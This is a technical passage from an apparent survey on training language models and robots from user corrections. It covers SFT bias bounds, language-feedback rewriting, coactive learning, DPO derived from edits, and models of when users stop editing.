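The trained policy imitates the corrector, including the noise in the corrector's choices. A corrector with a β of 2, choosing between two emails one point apart, writes the better one 88% of the time, and so does a perfect imitator. The developer can improve on this by sampling at a lower temperature, which makes probable texts more probable. Halving the temperature over whole texts has the same effect as doubling β, which raises the 88% to 98%. (Developers normally apply temperature word by word, which only approximates this.)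 But this is an improvement only if the optimal reading is right. If most users leave a stiff greeting in place because it isn't worth changing, a lower temperature makes the policy produce the stiff greeting more often.

Although Y doesn't appear in the SFT objective, training on X usually makes Y less likely. Suppose a model stores one score for each of the four emails, and writes the long formal one (Y) 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. One step of training on the short formal email (X) raises its score in proportion to 0.9 and lowers the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, which are 0.7 for Y and 0.1 for each casual email. Y's score falls most because the model was likely to write Y, and the same would happen to any other probable text, even one the user had never seen. In a real network the emails share parameters, so a close variant of X may also become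 more likely.

The objective also treats the words the user kept as part of the ideal answer. The log-probability of X is a sum with one term per word, so if the user changes three words in a 60-word email, the other 57 terms reinforce what the assistant had already written. These terms have less effect than their number suggests, because training raises a word's score in proportion to one minus the word's current probability. That factor is 0.05 for a word the model gave a 95% probability and 0.99 for a new word it gave 1%. Most of the learning therefore comes from the words the user introduced. The kept words matter more when the draft contained an unlikely phrase that the user left alone.

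### The bias that more data leaves

People don't always write ideal answers, and Misra and colleagues prove a bound on the error this causes in SFT. They describe the user by $q(X \mid Y)$, the probability of turning draft Y into X for a given prompt. An unedited draft counts as an edit with X equal to Y. The bound depends on γ, the lowest probability across all drafts that the user's edit produces the optimal response. A user with γ = 1 always writes the optimal response, as the optimal reading assumes in its noiseless form.

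Their target is a policy $\pi^*$ that makes the best trade-off between needing few edits and staying near the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which wrote the drafts. The optimal response is the text that $\pi^*$ makes most probable. They also assume a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(X \mid Y)}{q(Y \mid X)} = \frac{\pi^*(X)}{\pi^*(Y)}$$

If the target policy $\pi^*$ makes X four times as probable as Y, the user is four times as likely to change a draft Y into X as to change a draft X into Y. So if the drafts came from $\pi^*$, edits from Y to X would be exactly as frequent as edits from X to Y, and the edited texts would have the same distribution as the drafts.

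To compare policies, Misra and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never produce the same text. Their contraction lemma states that one round of editing shrinks the distance to the target by at least a factor of 1 − γ:

$$\text{distance}(q \circ \pi,\ \pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)\ \text{distance}(\pi,\ \pi^*)$$

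Here $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution of texts that results when π writes the drafts and the user edits them. If the assistant starts at a distance of 0.5 from the target and γ is 0.2, the edited texts are at most 0.4 from the target, because the user's edit produces the optimal text with probability at least 0.2, whatever the draft. That 20% is the same whether the assistant or the target policy wrote the drafts, so only the other 80% can differ.

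SFT learns to reproduce the edited texts, so with unlimited data it converges to $q \circ \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and goes no further. For n corrections, the proof gives

$$\text{distance}(\pi_{\text{SFT}},\ \pi^*) \le \Delta(n) + (1-\gamma)\ \text{distance}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\ \pi^*)$$

with high probability. The term Δ(n) is the error from having a finite sample, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose it is 0.1 with 10,000 corrections, the starting distance is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. The bound is then 0.5. With a million corrections Δ falls to 0.01 and the bound to 0.41, and no amount of further data brings it below 0.4.

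An upper bound alone wouldn't prove that any bias remains, but a small example shows that it can. Suppose only two emails are possible, and the target policy writes the short one 80% of the time, while the assistant writes it 30% of the time. The user shortens 20% of the long drafts and lengthens 5% of the short ones. These numbers satisfy the balance equation and give the same starting distance and γ as before. After editing, the short email makes up 42.5% of the log:

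$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.425$$

A model trained on an endless supply of such corrections writes the short email 42.5% of the time, which is 0.375 from the target. It misses because 84.5% of the drafts went through unedited, so it trains mostly on its own output. Dropping the unedited drafts would make the model overshoot, because about 90% of the remaining edits end in the short email.

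More rounds of editing would help, although more data from a single round doesn't. Suppose the developer deploys the trained model and collects edits to its new drafts. If the user keeps editing by the same rule, the lemma applies again, and the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and then to 0.256, ignoring sampling error. At that rate, it takes eleven rounds to guarantee a distance below 0.05.

The theorem has limited application to real corrections, partly because γ concerns a single exact text. If an email has hundreds of good versions, a user is very unlikely to produce one particular version, so the theorem guarantees little improvement over the original assistant. Misra and colleagues do let γ vary by prompt, and one form of their bound averages over prompts, so a few prompts on which the user rarely writes the optimal response don't ruin the result.

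The target policy depends on how much users edit, not directly on what they would most like. If a user accepts mediocre drafts, those drafts count as good, so a model can be close to $\pi^*$ and still write emails that the user considers only passable.

Even so, the theorem shows which assumption SFT depends on. Misra and colleagues' bound for DPO has no such leftover term. In their experiments with simulated users, SFT did worse when users fixed only some of a draft's faults.

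### Letting the model write the better answer

A developer can also try to make the assumption true by choosing training targets that really are good. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). A person comments on what is wrong with Y instead of writing X, a model rewrites Y to fit the comment, and the good rewrites become targets for SFT. Chen and colleagues reason that explaining a fault in a program often takes less work than repairing it.

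Their derivation starts from the same formula as the optimal reading. They want the model to match a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to exp(β × reward), and they show that fitting it amounts to supervised learning on samples from that distribution. They can't sample from it directly, so they draw rewrites and give more weight to those with higher reward. When β is very large, only the best rewrite for each task keeps any weight, and the objective becomes the log-probability of that one text. The learner in the optimal reading assumes that the corrector has already picked the best output, whereas ILF has to find a good one, which requires some way to measure reward.

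For code, tests provide that measure. Chen and colleagues used 974 short Python tasks, each with three tests, and CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters. They collected programs that failed the tests and asked people to explain the faults. In their example, a function that should add up every other number in a list adds up all of them, and the comment is to take the numbers in steps of two before summing. They then used a second copy of the model, trained on human repairs to a separate set of tasks, to rewrite each program to follow the comment. They discarded rewrites that still failed a test and fine-tuned the original model on the rest.

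On 100 other tasks, the model's success rate on a single attempt was 26% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own correct solutions lowered it to 22%, while ILF raised it to 36%. ILF also beat fine-tuning on programs that people had repaired by hand. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the optimal reading, because the reference solutions were correct but still made poor targets. One possible explanation is that the model learns more easily from code in its own style. If so, an X that a person writes from scratch may be a bad text to imitate even when it is an excellent answer. However, the test set was small and the model was far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what the method would do today.

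Chen and colleagues also applied ILF to summaries by GPT-3, with up to 5,000 pieces of feedback. Quality rose steadily with the amount of feedback, and at every size ILF matched or beat fine-tuning on human-written summaries. It came close to human quality only when combined with a second kind of feedback, people's choices between pairs of summaries. A separate model trained on those choices picked the best of several summaries from the ILF model.

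ILF uses Y only to produce the rewrite. In the same year, Stephan and colleagues also trained on Y itself, as the rejected output in a DPO pair, and Misra and colleagues later did the same.

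## What follows if X is only better than the original?

On the improvement reading, a correction shows only that X is better than Y. A learner could collect thousands of such comparisons without ever seeing a good answer, so it isn't obvious that it could learn to write one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proves that it can under certain conditions, using an algorithm and a bound that first appeared in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011).

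### Improvements of a guaranteed size

In *coactive learning*, the learner receives a prompt and presents Y, the user returns an improved X, and the learner updates before the next prompt. Shivaswamy and Joachims had search engines and recommendation systems in mind, but they also mention someone correcting a machine translation. They describe the user as searching for the best result within a set of options that the user determines, so X can fall well short of the best output overall, here called $X^*$.

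Knowing that X beats Y isn't enough for a guarantee, because the improvements could be too small to matter. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure each one against the improvement that was possible. Feedback is *α-informative* if

$$r(X) - r(Y) \ \ge\ \alpha\,[\,r(X^*) - r(Y)\,] - \xi$$

where α is between 0 and 1 and the slack ξ is zero or more. Suppose Y has a reward of 2 and the best output has a reward of 10. With α = 0.25 and no slack, X must score at least 4. If the user's edit makes the text worse and X scores 1, the inequality needs a slack of 3. Any correction satisfies it with enough slack, so α and ξ describe how good a user's corrections are without ruling any out.

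The learner never needs to know α or ξ. It does assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(\text{text}) = w^* \cdot \phi(\text{text})$. Here φ lists the features of a text for the given prompt, and $w^*$ contains the user's weights, which the learner can't see. The algorithm, called the *preference perceptron*, starts with all its own weights $w$ at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Present the output Y that scores highest under $w$.
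2. Receive X from the user.
3. Add $\phi(X) - \phi(Y)$ to $w$.

Suppose the meeting email has two features, brevity (+1 for short, −1 for long) and formality (+1 for formal, −1 for casual). At first all four possible emails score the same, and the assistant happens to write the long formal one. The user shortens it. The two versions differ by 2 on brevity and 0 on formality, so brevity gets a weight of 2. The next draft is short but may be casual. If it is casual and the user makes it formal, formality also gets a weight of 2, and the assistant writes short formal emails from then on.

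This update closely resembles a gradient step under the Bradley–Terry model. A gradient step on $\log \sigma(\beta[r(X) - r(Y)])$ also adds a multiple of $\phi(X) - \phi(Y)$. The multiple is β times the probability the learner currently assigns to the user preferring Y, which is at least one half here because the learner presented Y as its highest-scoring output. The perceptron uses a constant multiple instead.

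### Why the improvements add up

The proof compares two facts about the weights after T rounds. Each update adds $\phi(X_t) - \phi(Y_t)$, and the product of that difference with $w^*$ is the reward the user gained by correcting. The updates therefore sum to

$$w_{T+1} \cdot w^* = \sum_{t=1}^{T} [\,r(X_t) - r(Y_t)\,]$$

The other fact is that the weights can't grow quickly. Expanding the square of their length after one update gives

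$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,w_t \cdot [\phi(X_t) - \phi(Y_t)] + \|\phi(X_t) - \phi(Y_t)\|^2$$

The middle term is never positive, because $Y_t$ had the highest score under $w_t$. If no feature vector is longer than R, the last term is at most $4R^2$. After T rounds the squared length is therefore at most $4R^2T$, and the length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

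$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} [\,r(X_t) - r(Y_t)\,] \ \le\ 2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T}$$

The total improvement that the user makes over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average improvement per round must shrink towards zero. If each improvement covers at least a fraction α of the gap to the best output, the gaps must shrink too. Substituting the definition of α-informative feedback and dividing by αT gives the bound on average regret, which here means the average gap between $r(X^*)$ and $r(Y)$:

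$$\text{regret} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose there is no slack, and R and $\|w^*\|$ are both 1, so that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and regret can't exceed 2. After 400 rounds, the bound is 0.2 if α is 0.5 and 1.0 if α is 0.1. With α at 0.1, the bound takes 10,000 rounds to reach 0.2. Smaller improvements from the user slow learning, but the bound still approaches zero.

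Weak feedback may raise regret less than one would expect from these numbers. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users who improved search rankings, with α set to either 1.0 or 0.1. Regret was higher with the weaker feedback, but by much less than the factor of ten in the bound, because α is only a minimum and many of the improvements were larger. In a second simulation, the user answered each film recommendation with the worst film that still met the α condition. Even then, regret fell substantially within tens of rounds when α was moderate.

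### Where the guarantee weakens

Slack doesn't disappear with more data. If the average slack is 0.05 and α is 0.5, the first term of the bound stays at 0.1 however many rounds there are. Occasional bad edits needn't cause slack, though. A second version of the theorem bounds expected regret, and it requires the improvement to be large enough only on average over what the user might do.

A user who stops correcting too early is a bigger problem. Suppose the user leaves alone any draft whose reward is within 0.3 of the best possible, and otherwise gives α-informative corrections without slack. In a round with no correction, the improvement is zero, so the slack must be α times the remaining gap. Dividing by α gives back the gap, so the first term of the bound can be as large as 0.3 for every α. This makes sense because a learner whose drafts all fall within 0.3 of the best never receives another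 correction.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, found a similar effect in a simulation where programmed teachers corrected a small car only when its error exceeded a threshold. In two of three tasks the error levelled off well above zero, which they attribute to too high a threshold. They also extend the α-informative assumption to any feedback that a developer can translate into a loss over actions, and obtain the coactive update as a special case. They note that nobody can calculate α in practice, because that would require knowing the teacher's true standard. A developer therefore can't use the bound to work out how many corrections will be enough.

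No algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. To prove this, Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a case in which every prompt has its own feature and only two possible answers. Whichever answer the learner gives, the user's weights make the other one better by $2/\sqrt{T}$. The user always returns the best answer, so α is 1, but nothing learned from one prompt helps with the next. Average regret is exactly $2/\sqrt{T}$, the upper bound for α = 1. The construction needs as many features as rounds, so faster learning may be possible when a user's taste has only a few dimensions. It also doesn't show that the bound must depend on 1/α.

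The assumption of a linear reward matters more for language. If a user likes short emails to colleagues and long ones to clients, a brevity feature alone can't represent this preference, so someone has to supply a feature that combines length with recipient. When the features can't express the user's taste, the mismatch appears as slack. In another test, Shivaswamy and Joachims generated corrections from real relevance ratings that no linear model could fit perfectly, and regret levelled off above zero.

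The proof also assumes that the learner finds its own highest-scoring output. For search results, the learner can do this by sorting them. An assistant can't score every possible text, so the user may write an X that the assistant's weights already rank above Y. The middle term in the expansion is then positive, and the limit on the length of the weights no longer follows.

Developers also don't usually retrain a language model after every correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims give a bound for a learner that updates only once every k rounds, in which the second term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. With 400 corrections, α at 0.5 and an update after every 100 corrections, the bound rises from 0.2 to 2.0. Regret can't exceed 2 in this example, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

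### Correcting a robot arm

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) apply the algorithm to robot arms in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. They argue for accepting imperfect corrections because a perfect demonstration is hard to give. A person demonstrating a movement has to specify the position of every joint at every moment, whereas moving one badly placed point in the robot's own plan is much easier.

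Jain and colleagues used two robots, a PR2 for household chores and a Baxter for a grocery checkout. Each robot sampled possible trajectories, ranked them by its current estimate of the user's score, and showed the top ones in a simulator. The user could correct the robot by picking a lower-ranked trajectory that was better than the top one, or by moving a single point of the path. Users moved the point on Baxter by guiding its arm in a mode that made it feel weightless, and on the PR2 by dragging a marker on a screen. Picking another trajectory resembles choosing another of an assistant's drafts, and moving a point resembles editing the draft.

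The features described how the arm and the object it held moved, and how close that object came to others. They also included properties such as "fragile", "liquid" and "electronic", so a correction could teach the robot about carrying water near electronic devices in general, rather than near one laptop. Robots that had already trained on other tasks did better at first on new ones, but robots without that training caught up after enough corrections.

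Jain and colleagues also compared their method with one that treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. Experts had rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5 for the evaluation. The score below is the rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the highest rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Treats X as better than Y | 0.89 | 0.85 |
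| Treats X as the best possible | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to contradictory examples, which the second method accumulates because an X it has recorded as optimal may turn out to be worse than a later one. This is direct evidence for the improvement reading when corrections are partial. However, the methods also differ in how they train. The second refits a different kind of model to all previous corrections after every round, so the choice of reading may not account for the whole difference.

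In the user study, five people trained Baxter and two trained the PR2 on ten tasks each, giving feedback until they were satisfied with the top-ranked trajectory. They averaged about three re-rankings and two path adjustments per task. The Baxter users took about five and a half minutes per task, and relied more on moving the arm when the task was difficult. The study shows that a few small corrections can be enough, but nobody gave full demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether corrections are easier to give. The Baxter users rated their final trajectories only 3.8 out of 5 on average, so they were apparently satisfied with trajectories they considered imperfect.

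### Deriving DPO from edits

Language models are not linear in a short list of features, so training one on pairs requires another method, usually DPO. DPO's loss relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, but nobody compares two finished answers in an edit log. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model can still hold if users follow the balance equation from the analysis of SFT. In that equation, the ratio of the user's edit probabilities, $q(X \mid Y)/q(Y \mid X)$, equals the ratio of the target policy's probabilities, $\pi^*(X)/\pi^*(Y)$.

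Let $c(Y)$ be the *expected edit cost* of Y, meaning the average edit distance when the user corrects it. The target policy gives more probability to texts with a low cost:

$$\pi^*(Y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(Y)}{\kappa}\right)$$

Now suppose a log shows that one of two texts was edited into the other, but hides which was the draft. Either the assistant wrote Y and the user changed it to X, or the assistant wrote X and the user changed it to Y. The probability that X is the corrected version is the share of the first case:

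$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, q(X \mid Y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, q(X \mid Y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(X)\, q(Y \mid X)}$$

The ratio of the two terms in the denominator gives the odds. The balance equation replaces the ratio of edit probabilities with $\pi^*(X)/\pi^*(Y)$, and the formula for $\pi^*$ then cancels the reference probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, \pi^*(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)\, \pi^*(Y)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{c(Y) - c(X)}{\kappa}\right)$$

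It follows that

$$P(X \succ Y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(Y) - c(X)}{\kappa}\right)$$

This is the improvement reading with the reward equal to minus the expected edit cost and the rationality parameter β equal to 1/κ. Misra and colleagues omit κ from the result in their main text, which is correct only if κ is 1, but they include it in a lemma in the appendix.

The missing κ affects which loss a developer should use. At the target policy, the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals minus the cost divided by κ, plus a constant, so the loss that fits these preferences doesn't multiply the log ratios by κ. Misra and colleagues' proof uses that loss, but their experiments use standard DPO, which does multiply them by κ.

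The two emails from the analysis of SFT show the difference. There the assistant writes the short one 30% of the time, and the user's edits take 14% of all drafts from long to short and 1.5% the other way. Among edited pairs, the short email wins by odds of 9.33 to 1. DPO without the extra κ multiplies the assistant's original odds by this number:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{short})}{\pi(\text{long})} = 9.33 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 4$$

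Odds of 4 to 1 equal the target's 80%. DPO reaches this target, which SFT missed, because it accounts for how often the assistant originally wrote each draft. The unedited drafts that kept SFT from reaching the target have no effect on DPO, since their X and Y are the same text and the log ratios cancel. But if the developer uses standard DPO with κ set to 0.5, the trained model writes the short email 97% of the time.

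### What the pairs have to cover

With more than two texts, a policy can fit every pair in the log and still go wrong on texts that the log never compares. Misra and colleagues' theorem for DPO rules this out with a *coverage condition*. For each candidate policy π, they measure how far its log ratios are from the target's on a pair of texts:

$$\text{error}(X, Y) = \kappa \left|\, \log\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi^*(X)} - \log\frac{\pi(Y)}{\pi^*(Y)} \,\right|$$

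The condition compares two averages of this error. The first is over pairs with one text from π and one from the target, and the second is over pairs with one text from the reference policy and one from the target. For every candidate, the first average must be at most C times the second. If C is small, a policy that looks accurate on the reference policy's drafts is also accurate on its own.

Suppose the target and the reference policy each write a one-word email once in 10,000 times, but a candidate writes it 10% of the time. The candidate otherwise matches the target, with its other probabilities reduced in proportion. Only pairs that include the one-word email reveal the error. About 10% of the candidate's pairs include it but only 0.02% of the reference policy's do, so C has to be at least 500. Misra and colleagues expect C to be small when every candidate stays close to the reference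 policy, a condition that would exclude this candidate.

If the condition holds, along with the balance equation and some technical assumptions, DPO approaches the target as the number of corrections grows, however rarely the user writes the optimal response. The number needed can still be very large. It is proportional to C squared in the appendix proof, although the main text gives C without the square. It also grows with the inverse square of the logistic function's slope, because a learner can't estimate a reward difference well where the curve is nearly flat. The slope is 0.25 when the two texts are equally good, but about 0.000045 when β times the difference in reward is 10, so the second case needs about 30 million times as many corrections.

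In one step of their proof, Misra and colleagues treat the two texts in each logged pair as independent samples, one from the reference policy and one from the target policy. This is hard to reconcile with real editing, where the second text is an edit of the first. Under the balance equation, the two descriptions agree only if the user ignores the draft and writes a new text from the target policy every time. The corrected outputs would then already follow the target distribution, so SFT on enough of them would reach the target too, and DPO would have no advantage.

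We can repair the proof by stating the coverage condition for the pairs that are in the log, but this condition is harder to satisfy when users make small edits. If users change the greeting or cut a sentence but never alter the structure, the log contains no direct comparison between an email in paragraphs and one in bullet points. A candidate may then be badly wrong about which is better.

### Edits in both directions

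For the balance equation to hold, the user who cut the meeting email from three paragraphs to two sentences must sometimes, given those two sentences as a draft, expand them into exactly the same three paragraphs. If the target policy makes the short version a thousand times as probable as the long one, the user's chance of expanding the short draft must be a thousandth of their chance of cutting the long one. That chance could be zero only if the target policy gave the long version zero probability, but the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a positive probability to everything the assistant might write.

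Many ordinary corrections go only one way. People change "teh" to "the" and replace a wrong date with the right one, but they don't deliberately do the reverse. Misra and colleagues present the balance equation as a smooth description of how people behave, comparable to the Bradley–Terry assumption. A rough approximation may be good enough for training, but their only worked example is a user whose edits don't depend on the draft at all, in a setting where every change costs the same.

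A developer could rarely tell from a log of real edits whether the equation holds. To observe edits in both directions, the assistant would have to produce Y in one conversation and X, word for word, in another. That can happen with a two-word reply, but hardly ever with a 60-word email. The developer could instead count edits between groups of texts, such as how often users shorten long emails and lengthen short ones. However, the equation carries over to groups only if the drafts within each group follow the target policy's distribution, and the drafts in the log come from the reference policy.

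When every edit in the log goes the same way, DPO has no evidence about how much better X is. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios widens, so the data alone never tell the training to stop. (DPO can also go wrong in a different way when X and Y are nearly identical.)

A pair also can't show how far X is from the best output. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on $r(X) - r(Y)$, so raising a text's score from 2 to 4 gives the same evidence whether the best possible text scores 5 or 50. If every user in the log shortened the draft, the pairs are evidence for shorter emails but don't show when an email becomes too short, and a model that generalises from them may make emails too short.

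Coactive learning can fix this because the user keeps correcting the learner's new drafts. If the assistant starts writing one-line emails, the user will lengthen some of them, and those corrections provide the missing evidence that an email can be too short. A developer who trains once on a fixed log of edits doesn't get these corrections.

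## What follows if X is the nearest acceptable fix?

Knowing that a user prefers X to Y doesn't show how far X is from the best output. The nearest-fix reading can narrow this down, because it includes a reason why the user stopped at X. But a user might stop at an easy, good-enough fix for at least three reasons, and each has different implications for where the best output lies.

### Three reasons to stop editing

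Suppose the assistant drafts an email of 12 sentences, and the user's ideal email has two. An email of n sentences has the reward

$$r(n) = 10 - 0.1\,(n-2)^2$$

so the draft scores 0 and the ideal scores 10. The user shortens the draft by deleting sentences, and each deletion counts as one edit.

In the *effort model*, the corrector trades reward against effort, choosing X with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(X) - \lambda\, d(Y, X))$. If β and λ are both very large, the noise disappears and the corrector picks the X that maximises

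$$r(X) - p\, d(Y, X), \qquad p = \lambda/\beta$$

where p is the price of one edit in units of reward. Suppose the price is 0.4. Going from five sentences to four adds 0.5 to the reward, but going from four to three adds only 0.3, so the user stops at four sentences and a reward of 9.6. The user could have continued to the ideal $X^*$ and chose not to, which means that

$$r(X^*) - r(X) \ \le\ p\,[\,d(Y, X^*) - d(Y, X)\,]$$

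The ideal can therefore be better than X by at most the effort of making the remaining edits. In the example, this limit is 0.8 and the true gap is 0.4. When reward changes gradually, as it does with length, the ideal probably lies a little further in the direction of the edit, so a learner should aim for emails slightly shorter than X. When only one answer is right, as with a date, X is already the ideal.

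In the *threshold model*, the corrector makes the smallest change that brings the reward up to some level τ. If τ is 5, the user deletes three sentences and stops at nine, with a reward of 5.1. The learner can infer that X is acceptable and that every text closer to Y isn't, but not how much better the ideal is, since the user would stop at nine sentences even if a two-sentence email had a reward of 1,000. This corrector might rewrite a whole email to raise its reward from 4.9 to 5, but wouldn't delete one word to raise it from 5 to 9.

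In the *local-search model*, the corrector makes one small edit at a time and stops when no single edit would add at least some minimum gain g. With g at 0.4, this user stops at four sentences, just as in the effort model. The two models differ when a better text can be reached only through worse ones. Suppose a bulleted list would score 15, but an email that is half list and half prose would score less than plain prose. The user in the effort model compares finished texts and writes the list if the gain outweighs the effort. The local searcher never starts the list, because the first edit would make the email worse. In this model, X is evidence about texts one edit away, and the ideal may be a very different text.

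### Good enough every time or on average

Jeon and colleagues also call their chooser satisficing, but they mean that it falls short of the best reward by a certain amount on average, not that it stops at a threshold every time.

Suppose only three emails are possible: the draft (reward 0), a trimmed version (reward 6) and a complete rewrite (reward 10). A user with a threshold of 6 trims the draft every time, for an average shortfall of 4. A Boltzmann chooser has the same average shortfall when β is about 0.04, but leaves the draft alone 26% of the time, trims it 34% of the time and rewrites it 40% of the time.

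A learner that uses the Boltzmann model will therefore misread the first user. That model always makes the highest-reward choice the most probable, so if the user trims the email every time, the learner infers that the trimmed version is better than the rewrite. The draft also affects only the threshold user's choice. That user would leave the rewrite alone if the assistant had produced it, while the Boltzmann chooser has the same three probabilities whichever email the assistant drafts.

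### An effort term for robot arms

Robotics researchers have worked out a version of the effort model in detail for robots that learn from a push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extended the approach of Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. They give the person a reward with two parts:

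$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \|u\|^2$$

The features φ describe the task, for example how high the robot carries a cup, and θ contains the person's weights, which the robot can't observe. The second part penalises the force u the person applies, because the person would rather not push.

Ideally, the robot would work out how to act at each moment given everything θ might be. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden, and solving it takes too long for an arm that is already moving. Losey and colleagues therefore make three approximations:

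- The robot plans as if its current estimate of θ were correct, and learns from pushes in a separate step. It never acts just to find out more.
- It keeps only the most probable θ instead of a full set of beliefs.
- It converts each push into a whole intended trajectory $\xi_H$ by smoothly deforming its own trajectory $\xi_R$, and evaluates that instead of the push.

The probability of an intended trajectory is then

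$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(r(\xi_H) - \lambda \|\xi_H - \xi_R\|^2\big)$$

where r now includes only the task features. This is the formula for the nearest-fix reading, with β at 1 and a squared distance in place of the edit distance. The square makes a difference. A very small push costs almost nothing, so the person corrects even slight faults, though not completely. Edit distance charges as much for the first edit as for the tenth, so a user may leave a slight fault alone.

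To compare values of θ, the robot also needs the denominator, which covers every trajectory the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate it by expanding the exponent around the robot's own trajectory, which gives

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\big(r(\xi_H) - r(\xi_R) - \lambda \|\xi_H - \xi_R\|^2\big)$$

The effort term is now the same for every θ, so it has no effect on which θ is most probable. With a bell-shaped prior of variance α around the initial estimate, the most probable θ follows the update

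$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,[\,\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\,]$$

where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory. Losey and colleagues point out that this is the preference perceptron from coactive learning. They started from a model of effort and arrived at the update for the improvement reading, in which effort plays no part.

The approximation removes the effort term. Suppose each centimetre of displacement adds s to the task reward, and a push of x centimetres costs $\lambda x^2$. With the exact denominator, the probability of x is a bell curve centred on s/(2λ), so the value of s that best explains a push is 2λx. The harder the robot is to push, the stronger the preference that a given push reveals. With the approximate denominator, the log-probability $sx - \lambda x^2$ keeps rising with s, and only the prior limits the estimate. If the initial estimate is zero, the update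 gives αx, so the step size α replaces 2λ. By the same reasoning, a user who rewrites a paragraph on a phone shows a stronger preference than one who does it on a keyboard, but a learner with this update treats them alike unless the developer adjusts α.

The approximations increased regret only slightly in a small simulation. Losey and colleagues measured a normalised regret of 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower one that keeps a full set of beliefs. In most of their simulations, however, the simulated person didn't follow the effort model. The person waited until the robot's error passed a limit, then guided the robot all the way back to the desired path. The limit affected only when the person stepped in, not how far they moved the robot, so the corrected position was ideal.

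In the first of two user studies, ten people corrected an arm that carried a cup. It tilted the cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop, depending on the task. Each person worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that gave way and then resumed its original path. With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's motion came closer to the desired one. On seven-point scales, average ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, but they didn't find it more predictable. (The second study, with 12 people, concerned pushes that change something by accident.)

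This is good evidence for learning from corrections, but it doesn't test the effort term, because the other robot learned nothing. It also doesn't show that people naturally save effort, since the researchers had shown participants the desired path and told them to produce it with as little interaction as possible.

### When the learner keeps the rest the same

Jeon and colleagues use the same smooth deformation in the corrections row of their table, but without the effort penalty. The person specifies a displacement at one moment, and the learner fills in the rest. The new trajectory's closeness to the original is therefore not evidence that the person liked the rest of the path or was saving effort.

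The same distinction applies to text. If a user says "you should have said Tuesday", a learner might build X by replacing "Thursday" with "Tuesday" in a 60-word draft. The other 59 words stay the same because the learner kept them. If the user instead edits the draft directly and changes only the day, they left the other words alone when they could have changed them, and that may be evidence. A log that stores both corrections as the same pair of texts doesn't show which one happened.

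### Experts who improve one step at a time

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) adapts coactive learning to the local-search model. The expert receives a solution to a planning problem and improves it through a sequence of small operations, each of which must raise the solution's reward by at least g (κ in the paper). The paper measures the learner's success by the number of operations, C, rather than by the gap to the best solution.

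The earlier proof for the preference perceptron gives a bound on this cost almost immediately. C operations add at least gC to the reward, and the total improvement over T rounds is at most $2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T}$. The average number of operations per round is therefore at most

$$\frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{g\sqrt{T}}$$

That proof required the learner's own weights to rank Y at least as high as X, which is hard to guarantee when the learner can't search every possible output. Goetschalckx and colleagues solve this by recording every intermediate version and training the learner on the last one that its weights rank below Y. At least one version qualifies if Y was the best text within one operation by those weights, because the expert's first operation must then produce a version that ranks lower. For text, this would require a log of the user's edits in order, not just the final X. The bound counts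 only the operations up to the chosen version.

Goetschalckx and colleagues also propose multiplying each update by the number of operations, so that the learner changes more after a long correction. The total number of operations over all rounds is then at most

$$\frac{4R^2\,\|w^*\|^2}{g^2}$$

however long learning continues. With R and $\|w^*\|$ at 1 and g at 0.1, this is 400 operations. The original perceptron's bound allows 2,000 over the first 10,000 rounds, and keeps growing.

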